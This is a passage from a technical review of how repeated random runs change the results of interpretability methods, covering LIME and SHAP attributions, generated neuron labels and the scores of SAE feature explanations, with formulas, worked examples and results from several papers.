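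## Feature attributions computed from random samples

Repeating a feature attribution takes far less compute than training another SAE, so there is little reason to publish an attribution from a single run. Here, a feature is part of the input, such as a column in a patient's record, not a direction learned by an SAE. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) ran LIME ten times and scored the agreement between the runs in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

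### How LIME works

LIME approximates a complicated model near one input with a short linear formula. For a table of data, a run has five steps:

1. Draw new data points at random, taking each feature from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as in the training data.
2. Run the model on every new point and record its predictions.
3. Weight each point by its closeness to the original input, using exp(−distance² / *w*). The kernel width *w* sets the size of the neighbourhood.
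4. Select a few features, usually with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear regression to the weighted points with only those features, and report its coefficients.

If the model is deterministic, all the randomness comes from step 1. A new set of points changes the correlations slightly, which can make step 4 select a different feature when two are nearly tied. For images, LIME hides random patches instead of drawing new values.

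In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to classify breast tumours from 30 features. They then ran LIME 100 times on the same test case, with 1,000 new points per run and five features per explanation. LIME selected only three features consistently, and the order of those three varied between runs.

### How sampled SHAP values work

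SHAP divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a profit among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average prediction when the features in the set *S* keep their actual values and the others take values from background data, usually rows of the training set. With *d* features, the value of feature *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = (1/*d*) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|)

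The sum runs over all sets *S* without feature *i*, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets of the same size. The formula therefore averages what feature *i* adds to sets of each size, then averages those averages over the sizes.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and savings. Its average prediction is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.40 with income, 0.50 with savings and 0.80 with both. Income adds 0.10 on its own and 0.30 after savings, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.20. Savings adds 0.20 on its own and 0.40 after income, so its value is 0.30. The two values sum to 0.50, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

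Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so KernelSHAP, a common program for estimating SHAP values, draws a random sample of subsets and computes the values by linear regression. The choice of background rows is also random.

For both sources, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. This is because the mean of *n* independent draws with variance *σ*² has variance *σ*²/*n*. LIME's coefficients come from a regression instead of a plain average, but with many points their error falls at the same rate.

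### When to stop sampling subsets

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found a way to measure KernelSHAP's sampling error during a single run. The program computes separate estimates from small batches of *m* subsets while it collects all *n* subsets for the final answer. The variance between batches then gives the variance of the final answer:

Var(*n* subsets) ≈ (*m*/*n*) × Var(*m* subsets)

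One recommendation is to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation of any feature's estimated SHAP value is below a fraction *t*, such as 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values.

Suppose the most variable feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 across batches of 500 subsets. After 10,000 subsets, its standard deviation is about 0.02 × √(500/10,000), or 0.0045. If the largest and smallest attributions are 0.30 apart, the limit is 0.003, so the program should continue until it has sampled about 500 × (0.02/0.003)², or 22,000, subsets.

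Covert and Lee could prove the 1/*n* rate only for a modified version of KernelSHAP, but the original also followed it in their experiments. In 250 runs on one census income prediction, almost all of the original's error was variance rather than bias. The spread between runs is therefore a good guide to the distance from the exact SHAP values for the same background data. They also reduced the number of samples needed about ninefold on average across four datasets by evaluating each random subset together with its complement, the set of features left out.

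The stopping rule treats *v*(*S*) as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation from the choice of background rows. A run can meet the 1 per cent limit and still give different values with a different hundred background rows. Averaging SHAP values over several random backgrounds of equal size gives the same result as one run with all those rows combined, apart from the error from sampling feature subsets.

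### How S-LIME decides whether it needs more points

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME applies a similar idea to the selection of features. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with the part of the predictions that the formula doesn't yet reproduce. S-LIME compares the two best candidates, with correlations *c*₁ and *c*₂, and accepts the first only if

*c*₁ − *c*₂ > *z* × √(2*V*/*n*)

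Here *V*/*n* is the estimated variance of the difference with *n* points, and *z* is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both runs, since the test predicts whether a second run would select the same feature. If the gap is too small, the program multiplies the number of points by the square of the ratio of the required gap to the observed gap and starts again, so a gap half as large as required leads to four times as many points.

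Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on the tumour case and on a patient from a second dataset. For that patient, a neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 features. They measured how closely the runs agreed on the top feature, the top two and so on by averaging the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs.

| Features compared | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
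|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the tumour, all LIME runs produced the same top two features, but not always in the same order. An index of 0.61 for the top feature would result if fifteen runs produced one order and five produced the other.

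LIME always used 1,000 points, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient. The table therefore shows that more points help, but not that the test works better than using the maximum every time. S-LIME needs a maximum because no number of points can separate two equally important features. It stops testing once it reaches the maximum, so a report should state whether this happened. The fifth tumour feature still varied because two features had almost the same local influence.

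### Variable and coefficient stability indices

Visani and colleagues defined two indices for repeated LIME runs, both from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of shared features by the number each run selects, then averages the results over all pairs and multiplies by 100. Two runs that each select five features and share four have a VSI of 80 but a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67, so VSI and Jaccard values are not interchangeable.

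The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent feature coefficients are across runs. Each run that selects a feature gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that feature's coefficient. For each feature, the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap is calculated, and the CSI is the average of these percentages.

The CSI is lenient. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, and wide intervals overlap easily, so imprecise coefficients can still score well. The CSI also leaves out runs that did not select the feature, so it needs to be reported with the VSI. Reporting the coefficients' standard deviations as well shows how large the differences are.

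### Why stability alone is the wrong target

Both indices can be high for a poor explanation. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, varied LIME's kernel width on a curve with a single input variable. As the neighbourhood widened, the CSI rose, because points further apart determine the slope of a line more precisely. But *R*², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the linear formula reproduces, fell, because a straight line cannot follow a curve over a long distance.

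OptiLIME lets the user choose a minimum *R*², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest neighbourhood that reaches it. This gives the most stable coefficients for that quality of fit.

Too wide a neighbourhood can hide differences between individuals. Visani and colleagues explained a model that uses 79 features to predict the risk of death. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. A neighbourhood that covered both people could give a very stable coefficient between the two values, which would be wrong for both people.

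Stability can also come from LIME's ridge penalty, a default setting that pulls coefficients towards zero. In a small neighbourhood, the penalty can outweigh the data and keep the coefficients so close to zero that they vary little between runs. Even a high *R*² measures fit only at the points LIME drew. LIME draws each feature independently, so some of these points may combine values that never occur together in real data.

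### Sensitivity to settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested seven attribution methods on 1,735 photographs. LIME's maps of important image regions changed with the random seed and the number of samples. To score a map, they added pixels to a blank image, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier recognised the object. The average score over all photographs varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of patches as when they changed the seed.

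Despite this ratio, the seed may still matter for a single photograph. If seed noise is independent between photographs, averaging over 1,735 of them reduces it by a factor of about 42, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of a setting that shifts most scores in the same direction. Someone who needs to explain one prediction should measure the spread for that prediction.

More samples can also make a map smoother without making it more specific to the network. SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients, which measure its sensitivity to each pixel, over noisy copies of an image. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, increasing the number of copies from 50 to 800 raised the similarity between one network's SmoothGrad map and a different network's plain gradient map from 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 means identical.

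### Separating SHAP's own randomness from retraining

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two seeds for each run. The model seed controls training, and the explainer seed controls which background rows and feature subsets KernelSHAP samples. Changing only the explainer seed shows the noise of the attribution method. To see how much explanations differ between retrained models, the paper changes only the model seed.

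They tested six kinds of model on three datasets: 45,960 income records, 988 credit applications and 392 diabetes records. KernelSHAP used 100 background rows, or 50 for diabetes. They compared explanations in three ways:

- **Distance** is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the SHAP values.
- **Top-three Jaccard distance** is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the three most important features. Replacing one of the three gives 0.5.
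- **Rank-biased overlap** compares whole rankings and gives more weight to the top.

Retraining caused most of the disagreement on the two small datasets, but on the income data the explainer seed caused more than retraining did, probably because models trained on so many records differ little. The income data has only eight features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 256 feature subsets, which would leave the background rows as its only source of randomness.

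The distances were often close to zero even when the top three features changed considerably. In the credit data, one feature was clearly the most important and the next few were nearly tied, so tiny changes in value reordered them. In one credit example, two runs on the same model and applicant had no top-three feature in common. SHAP values for confident predictions varied less, but they were also smaller, and their order still changed.

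Hwang and colleagues found that the top-three distances often approached those of a random reference model. They built that model's rankings by adding noise to one shared order, and chose the amount of noise to resemble what they had observed in SHAP, so the result doesn't mean that SHAP ranks features at random. They plotted the results without stating averages or the number of reruns, so the evidence is stronger for which source dominates than for the size of the effect.

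### Retrained models that agree on predictions

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that many explanations of text classifiers, including LIME's, depended on which training run produced the model. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested this with networks that made almost identical predictions. They trained a speech network with nine seeds to identify a speaker, the speaker's gender or the content of a command, and accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task.

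The overlap between two networks is the share of their top 20 per cent of features that they have in common. Random scores would give an overlap of about 20 per cent. For most combinations of task, input format and method, the overlap was less than 60 per cent, and for LIME it was usually barely above the random level.

Shen and colleagues do not describe repeating LIME on the same network, so LIME's result mixes its sampling noise with real differences between the networks. Integrated Gradients uses no random sampling, because it averages gradients along a fixed path from silence to the recording. It did better than LIME but also usually stayed below 60 per cent. This disagreement between networks could mean that the method is unreliable, or that the networks rely on different cues, which is possible because a speaker's gender is audible throughout a recording.

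Agreement on the commands was much higher when Shen and colleagues silenced whole words instead of 10-millisecond spans. Averaging scores for the short spans by word did not have this effect. Researchers should therefore choose meaningful features before computing attributions.

### A procedure for LIME and SHAP

1. **Decide what to repeat.** For a claim about one trained model, keep the model and change the explainer seed, including the background rows for SHAP. For a claim about a training method, retrain the model as well and record the two kinds of spread separately.
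2. **Remove avoidable randomness.** With up to about ten features, evaluate every subset in SHAP.
3. **Make ten trial runs for each prediction.** Compute the standard deviation of every feature's value and count how often each feature reaches the top of the list.
4. **Add samples until the spread is small enough.** For SHAP, use Covert and Lee's rule for the subsets and increase the background rows until a new draw of rows changes little. For LIME, use S-LIME's test and state the maximum number of points.
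5. **Check LIME's fit.** Report *R*² and repeat the runs with a narrower and a wider neighbourhood.

The main result should be the values with their standard deviations, because a ranking gives features different positions even when their values barely differ. Features can change order between runs even under Covert and Lee's 1 per cent limit. In the example with a limit of 0.003, two features whose true values differ by 0.004 would swap places in about one run in six if their errors were independent.

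When people will act on a short list of features, such as the three main reasons a bank gives an applicant for a refusal, the list needs a separate test of whether it changes between runs. The report can then give the share of runs in which each feature made the list and mark near-ties, for example "savings: 0.12, SD 0.01, in the top three in 10 of 10 runs; credit history: 0.05, SD 0.01, in 6 of 10".

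## Combining the descriptions a neuron receives in different runs

SHAP values from ten runs have a mean and a standard deviation, but there is no mean of "shark" and "blue water". A researcher can still count text labels:

1. Choose the number of runs and write down a rule for which labels mean the same.
2. Run the whole method each time with a new seed and keep every result, including runs that produce no label.
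3. Group the labels by the rule and count each group.
4. Report the commonest label with its share of the runs, then the rival labels with theirs.

In an invented example, ten runs on one neuron give "shark" six times, "fish" three times and "blue water" once. The top share is 0.60. A second number, the pair agreement *A*, is the chance that two different runs picked at random from the ten agree:

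*A* = Σ *k*(*k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of runs and *k* the number in each group. The six "shark" runs form 15 agreeing pairs and the three "fish" runs form 3, so *A* is 18/45, or 0.40. Pair agreement also depends on how the other labels are distributed. If the remaining four runs had all given different labels, the top share would still be 0.60, but *A* would fall to 0.33.

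If the rule treats "shark" and "fish" as the same, the same ten runs form groups of nine and one, the top share rises to 0.90, and the pair agreement rises to 36/45, or 0.80. Because the choice of rule changes these figures, researchers have to make it before they see the results, and it helps to publish the original labels.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a label occurs. If six of the ten produce "shark", the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for its share is 0.31 to 0.83, so "shark" might not remain the most common label with more runs.

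### Deciding which labels mean the same

Exact matching works when a method picks labels from a fixed list, but free-text labels require a looser rule. A common one is to turn each label into a vector and merge labels whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Bai and colleagues did this in a version of Describe-and-Dissect that returns several labels per neuron, keeping only the top label if the CLIP similarity between the final labels exceeded 0.81.

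That threshold may not suit other labels or other text models. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the labels from Describe-and-Dissect had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76 to the correct class names, so a threshold of 0.81 would probably separate many labels from names they paraphrase. MPNet, another model for comparing texts, gave the same pairs an average of 0.46. When Bai and colleagues compared labels from three description methods with human descriptions, the two models ranked the methods in opposite orders. A researcher can set the threshold by asking people to mark pairs of labels from other neurons as the same or different, and then keep it fixed. Requiring every pair within a group to pass the threshold is also safer. Otherwise "shark" can join "fish", "fish" can join "aquarium", and the group ends up with labels that have little in common.

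A shark is a fish, so no threshold can determine whether to merge the descriptions "shark" and "fish". Nine runs support the claim that the neuron responds to some kind of fish, and six of those also support the narrower claim that it responds to sharks. Testing the neuron on pictures of other fish would show which claim is better.

Labels can also agree because a method gives many neurons the same one. When Bai and colleagues described the fourth layer of a ResNet-50 for satellite images, "fishing" was the concept for 41.65 per cent of the neurons. Two descriptions of different neurons would therefore agree on "fishing" about 17 per cent of the time. Removing all these neurons left the network's accuracy at exactly 95.26 per cent, so the label probably revealed little about how the network classifies land. To correct for such agreement, a researcher can compute *E*, the share of agreeing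 pairs when the two descriptions belong to different neurons, and report

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

With *A* = 0.40 and *E* = 0.17, the corrected agreement is 0.28.

### Repeated runs of generated descriptions

There is little published evidence on how often generated descriptions change between runs. Apart from the two pruning figures for the satellite network, Bai and colleagues mostly tested the effect of changing a component. They replaced BLIP with BLIP-2 for 50 neurons in each of four layers, and the old and new labels had an average CLIP similarity of 0.870. Without a comparison between two runs that both use BLIP, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from BLIP-2 and how much from chance.

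A second test has the same gap. On 26 neurons of the last layer, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the similarity to the correct class names from 0.64 to 0.76. But the GPT-3.5 version had averaged 0.76 over the whole layer. Either the 26 neurons were unusually hard or the GPT-3.5 run on them went unusually badly, and a second run would have helped to tell which.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which depends less on chance once its models are trained. Its captioning model was trained on descriptions that crowdworkers wrote for 20,000 neurons. MILAN searches for the description that is most probable given the neuron's image regions, with a penalty for descriptions that would be probable for any neuron. This rule involves no random sampling, so any large variation would have to come from the search or from retraining the models.

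An agent has more opportunities to vary. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, in which a vision-language model proposes what a neuron detects, tests the idea by generating or editing images, and revises it. Each experiment depends on the previous results, so a small early difference can change the rest of the investigation. In a comparison of description methods, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used MAIA with GPT-4o and got no description for about 10 neurons of a ResNet-50 and 20 of a vision transformer. It then reran MAIA on only those neurons. This fills the gaps but gives difficult neurons an extra attempt, so a count of results across repeated runs should include "no description" as a result.

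Repeating runs does not reveal errors that all the runs share. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also uses MAIA, includes a prompt warning that the dogs, cats and landscapes mentioned in the instructions are not evidence about the neuron. If an agent copied "dogs" from its instructions in every run, that label would have a top share of 1.00.

Other recent pipelines generate a single description. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) use the same procedure of calling a language model once per feature and then checking the description on other samples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) prints its agent's full prompt for reproducibility.

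### How the sample of images affects the label

All these repeats would use the same images, but a different sample of images can change the label even if the method itself is deterministic. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) analyses this effect for methods that choose a label from a list.

They treat a neuron as a function *f*(*x*) that gives an activation for each image *x*, and a concept as a function *c*(*x*) that gives the probability that *x* shows the concept. The similarity sim(*f*, *c*) compares the two over all images of the kind under study. A program can only estimate it on a probing dataset *D*, and picks the concept with the highest estimate from a list *C*:

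*ĉ* = argmax sim(*f*, *c*; *D*), over all *c* in *C*

CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both fit this definition, with different measures of similarity.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active and the concept present, or neither. For *n* randomly drawn images and a list of |*C*| concepts, the error of every estimate is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than

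√( ln(2|*C*|/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

The true similarity of the chosen concept is then lower than that of the best concept in the list by at most twice this error. With 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the error is at most 0.023 with 95 per cent probability. Increasing the list to 20,000 concepts raises this limit only to 0.026, while using four times as many images halves it.

Rare concepts need many more images under some measures. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it, so 0.5 is the level of chance. If a share *ρ* of the images shows the concept, the error limit for a single concept is

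√( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)*n*) )

With 10,000 images, the estimate could be wrong by 0.06 if 5 per cent of them show the concept, but by 0.43 if only 0.1 per cent do, which would make it almost useless on this scale.

Yan and colleagues checked these results on 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Accuracy had the smallest errors for both common and rare concepts. For rare concepts, AUC and recall (the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron) had much larger errors than the other measures. A second simulation with 1,000 candidate concepts confirmed that the error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images.

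Accuracy can still be a poor measure even when its error is small. In the rare-concept simulation, the neuron was active for 5 per cent of images and detected the concept in nine cases out of ten, which gives an accuracy of 0.9508. A concept that appears in no image would score 0.95, so the two are hard to tell apart even with a precise estimate.

In one real example, CLIP-Dissect labelled a ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising" with 100 images, "slogan" with 1,000, and "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000.

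### The bootstrap ensemble

Yan and colleagues measure how much the label depends on the sample by running the method on *K* bootstrap resamples of the probing dataset and counting how often each label appears. The table shows the average share of runs that produce the most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top share | Network Dissection, top share | CLIP-Dissect, labels for 90% | Network Dissection, labels for 90% |
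|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

Both methods give identical results when rerun on the same images, so all this variation comes from resampling the images. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of the activation within each image, but this would not explain its low share on ConvNeXt-Base. The counts treat each list entry as a separate label, so near-synonyms lower the shares.

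The extra runs can add little time because the program computes the activations only once. On ConvNeXt-Base, computing the activations took 212 seconds. Resampling took another 65 seconds with 1,198 concepts, but 349 seconds with 20,000.

### A set of concepts instead of one label

Yan and colleagues build a set of plausible concepts from these counts. They add labels in order of frequency until the set covers a chosen number of runs, 95 out of 100 in their experiments. If 100 resamples gave "shark" 60 times, "fish" 30 times, "blue water" 6 times and other labels 4 times, the set would contain the first three.

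They also give a lower limit for the probability that the set contains the right concept. "Right" means the concept in the list with the highest true similarity to the neuron. It could still be a poor description if the list has nothing better. The result rests on two assumptions: the right concept is in the list, and its similarity is at least Δ higher than that of every other concept. If *k* runs gave a label in the set, the limit is

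P ≥ Σ C(*K*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *K* − *k* − 1

C(*K*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *K*. The error probability of one run, *p*, is the value at which the error limit for the whole list equals Δ/2. With *K* = 100 and *k* = 95, the formula gives a guarantee of 99.7 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, but only 44 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent.

These percentages are hard to rely on. The sum gets smaller as the set covers more runs, and when all 100 runs agree, the sum has no terms and the guarantee is zero. The last line of the proof also swaps *p* and 1 − *p*. More fundamentally, the proof treats the runs as independent trials, although all the resamples come from one dataset. If that dataset shows sharks only in blue water, every resample does too, and every run can produce the same wrong label.

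The second assumption is also hard to satisfy. With accuracy as the metric, 50,000 images and 1,198 concepts, the right concept must score 0.022 higher than every other concept for an error probability of 1 per cent. A concept list that contains both "dog" and "canine" would probably fail this condition for a neuron that detects dogs.

The set still usefully summarizes which labels persist across resampling. A researcher could check how often such sets contain the right concept by building them for last-layer neurons, whose classes are known.

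### Rerunning the generator or resampling the images

For a method such as Describe-and-Dissect, rerunning with new seeds on the same images shows how much the generated label varies, and rerunning on new samples of images shows how much it depends on the probing dataset. A crossed or nested design can measure both. For example, a researcher could draw ten resamples and run the generator three times on each. If pairs of runs on the same resample agree 80 per cent of the time and pairs on different resamples only 45 per cent, the choice of images contributes much of the variation.

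If a method describes only a neuron's ten most activating images, copies of one image in a bootstrap sample could fill several of those ten places. The program should therefore remove duplicates before it selects the images.

### Scoring a description with generated images

Choosing the best description requires a score, because counting labels only shows which description is most common. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores a description by generating 50 images from it with Stable Diffusion XL. It runs these images and a set of ordinary control images through the network, then computes the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image. A second score takes the difference between the average activations for generated and control images and divides it by the standard deviation of the control activations.

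New images can change a description's score, so Kopf and colleagues repeated the image generation with ten seeds for six last-layer neurons of ResNet-18, using the correct class names as descriptions. The mean AUC was 0.9984, and the largest standard deviation across seeds was 0.0038, for "beer bottle".

This spread is small partly because the scores are close to their maximum of 1. Descriptions of hidden neurons often fit less well, so their scores have more room to vary. The AUC is the average share of control images that each of the 50 images ranks above. If those shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the AUC is 0.3/√50, or 0.042. Two independently scored descriptions would then have to differ by about 0.12 before the difference was unlikely to be noise.

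The standard deviations in the main CoSy results, such as 0.93 ± 0.11 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-18, measure the spread across 50 neurons, not across repeated runs. New seeds also cannot correct for concepts that the image generator draws poorly. Kopf and colleagues think MILAN scores low partly because it sometimes gives labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "nothing".

### Choosing one answer

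The most common label is the easiest to justify, because its share of the runs shows how often the method returns it. It works badly when the same idea is worded in many ways across runs, or when two labels are almost tied.

Asking a language model to summarise all the labels keeps more information. In the invented example, it might return "sharks and other fish in blue water". But no run produced that description, so it has no share of the runs, and the extra model call adds randomness. The summary may also be too general, since a vague phrase fits almost any set of labels. A researcher who uses a summary should repeat the summarising step and score the result like any other description.

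Selecting the best-scoring label can correct a vague first answer. In Describe-and-Dissect, selection changed one neuron's label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". Bai and colleagues asked people to rate the labels of 200 neurons with and without selection. Selection raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, but made no difference in the first layer. This was a fair test because the ratings played no part in choosing the labels.

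The winning description's score tends to overestimate its quality. Each score is the true quality plus some error, and the highest score tends to have a positive error. Suppose five descriptions all have a true AUC of 0.70 and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.04. The highest of the five scores will be 0.747 on average. The same happens when CLIP-Dissect picks the best of 20,000 words. Yan and colleagues' error limit covers this case because it applies to every concept in the list at once.

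The remedy is to choose the label with one set of images and score it again on images not used to choose it. For CoSy, that means generating 50 new images, and the winner's expected score in the example returns to 0.70. The single-call pipelines from 2026 already check each description on samples that the language model did not see. If someone used those samples to choose the best of ten descriptions for a feature, they would need another set to score the winner.

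## How stable the scores of automatic explanations are

Scoring a description on fresh samples corrects for the bias of having chosen it for its high score, but the new score still depends on which samples the program draws. Researchers also use such scores to compare whole SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores of SAE features change with different texts, models or wording.

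### The explain-and-score pipeline

The pipeline has two stages. First, a language model called the explainer reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common, for example "mathematical equations and formulas". Then a second model, the scorer, reads the description and some texts without their activations, and predicts where the feature is active. Van der Ben and colleagues computed four scores:

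- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Detection.** The scorer decides for each text whether it activates the feature. The score is the AUC for up to ten of the most activating texts against ten random texts that leave the feature inactive, with 0.5 as the level of chance.
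- **Fuzzing.** The program marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is again an AUC.
- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, as 0, 1 or 2. The program discards the texts rated 1 and ranks the others by activation. The score is 1 if every text rated 2 activates the feature more than every text rated 0.

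Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Purity comes from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), but *Semantic Regexes* (2025) computes it with an adapted setup. The detection score is an AUC here, but according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEBench uses the scorer's accuracy.

### Intraclass correlation and Jaccard lift

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features:

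ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one sample of texts, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on another. The average variance within a feature is 0.013. The features' means are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the variance of those means is 0.040. Each mean averages two scores, so noise contributes half of 0.013, or about 0.007, to that variance. Subtracting it leaves 0.033 for real differences between features. The ICC is therefore 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.013), or about 0.71.

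Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good. The estimated ICC can be negative if the features' means differ by less than noise alone would produce.

Top-*k* Jaccard lift measures whether the same features come out on top each time. For the *k* best features out of *N*, two random selections would have a Jaccard index of about

*J*(chance) = *k* / (2*N* − *k*)

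and the lift is the observed index divided by this value. For the top 10 of 250 features, the chance level is 10/490, or 0.02. A lift of 1 is no better than chance, and a lift of 44 means that the two lists share nine or ten of their ten features.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs for two open language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and scored them on texts of 32 tokens. Each experiment changed one thing:

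- **Random draw.** Five times, the program drew ten texts from the hundred that activated the feature most, and produced a new explanation and new scores.
- **Corpus.** The texts came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the texts stayed the same.
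- **Architecture.** The explanations described features from three types of SAE.

A feature in one SAE has no natural counterpart in another, so the ICC covers only the first four experiments. The table lists the values for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
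| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on simulation and detection scores. On Apertus, the lift for the top ten features was 43.8 for both scores. With new draws, however, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the ten best features in one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten best in the next.

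The paraphrase results may be slightly too good because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation and from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity, though it rose slightly for detection and fuzzing.

### Low ICC without much noise

An ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features hardly differ in score. The within-feature standard deviation, which is roughly the standard deviation of all scores times √(1 − ICC), helps distinguish the two cases.

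Detection on Apertus had an ICC of 0.93 across paraphrases and 0.07 across draws. The standard deviation between features was about 0.157 in the paraphrase experiment and 0.049 in the draw experiment, which covered fewer features. The within-feature standard deviations are therefore 0.043 and 0.047, respectively. The noise was almost the same in both experiments, so nearly all the difference in ICC comes from how much the features differed. With ten active and ten inactive texts, one changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05, so the noise amounts to about one answer in twenty.

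Fuzzing has a similar problem. Its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to chance, so there was little real difference between features to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to wording rather than meaning, but a scorer that was mostly guessing would also produce an ICC near zero.

Simulation scores were noisy across draws, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35 between features, and the scores of single features moved by much more than that. One Pythia feature got almost the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

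The way the program computed the simulation score may explain part of this noise. The paper defines the score over tokens, but the printed prompt has the scorer give one number per text. A correlation over ten texts is very imprecise. Its standard deviation would be about 0.33 if predictions and activations were unrelated. All the drawn texts also activate the feature strongly, and a short description gives the scorer little basis for ranking ten texts full of equations.

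### Differences between corpora

A feature that scores well on code and badly on Wikipedia may be specific to code. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that specialisation cannot explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text. But the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, which weakens this argument. A second sample of texts from the Pile would have shown how much scores change when the corpus stays the same.

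Some features also had very few activating texts. Of the 258 Pythia features active in at least one of the four corpora, only 121 had ten or more activating texts in every corpus. One or two unusual texts can easily change the explanation or score of a rare feature.

### Average scores also change

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that average scores are stable and hide how much the scores of single features vary. This is true of detection scores, but in their appendix, average simulation scores differ widely between draws.

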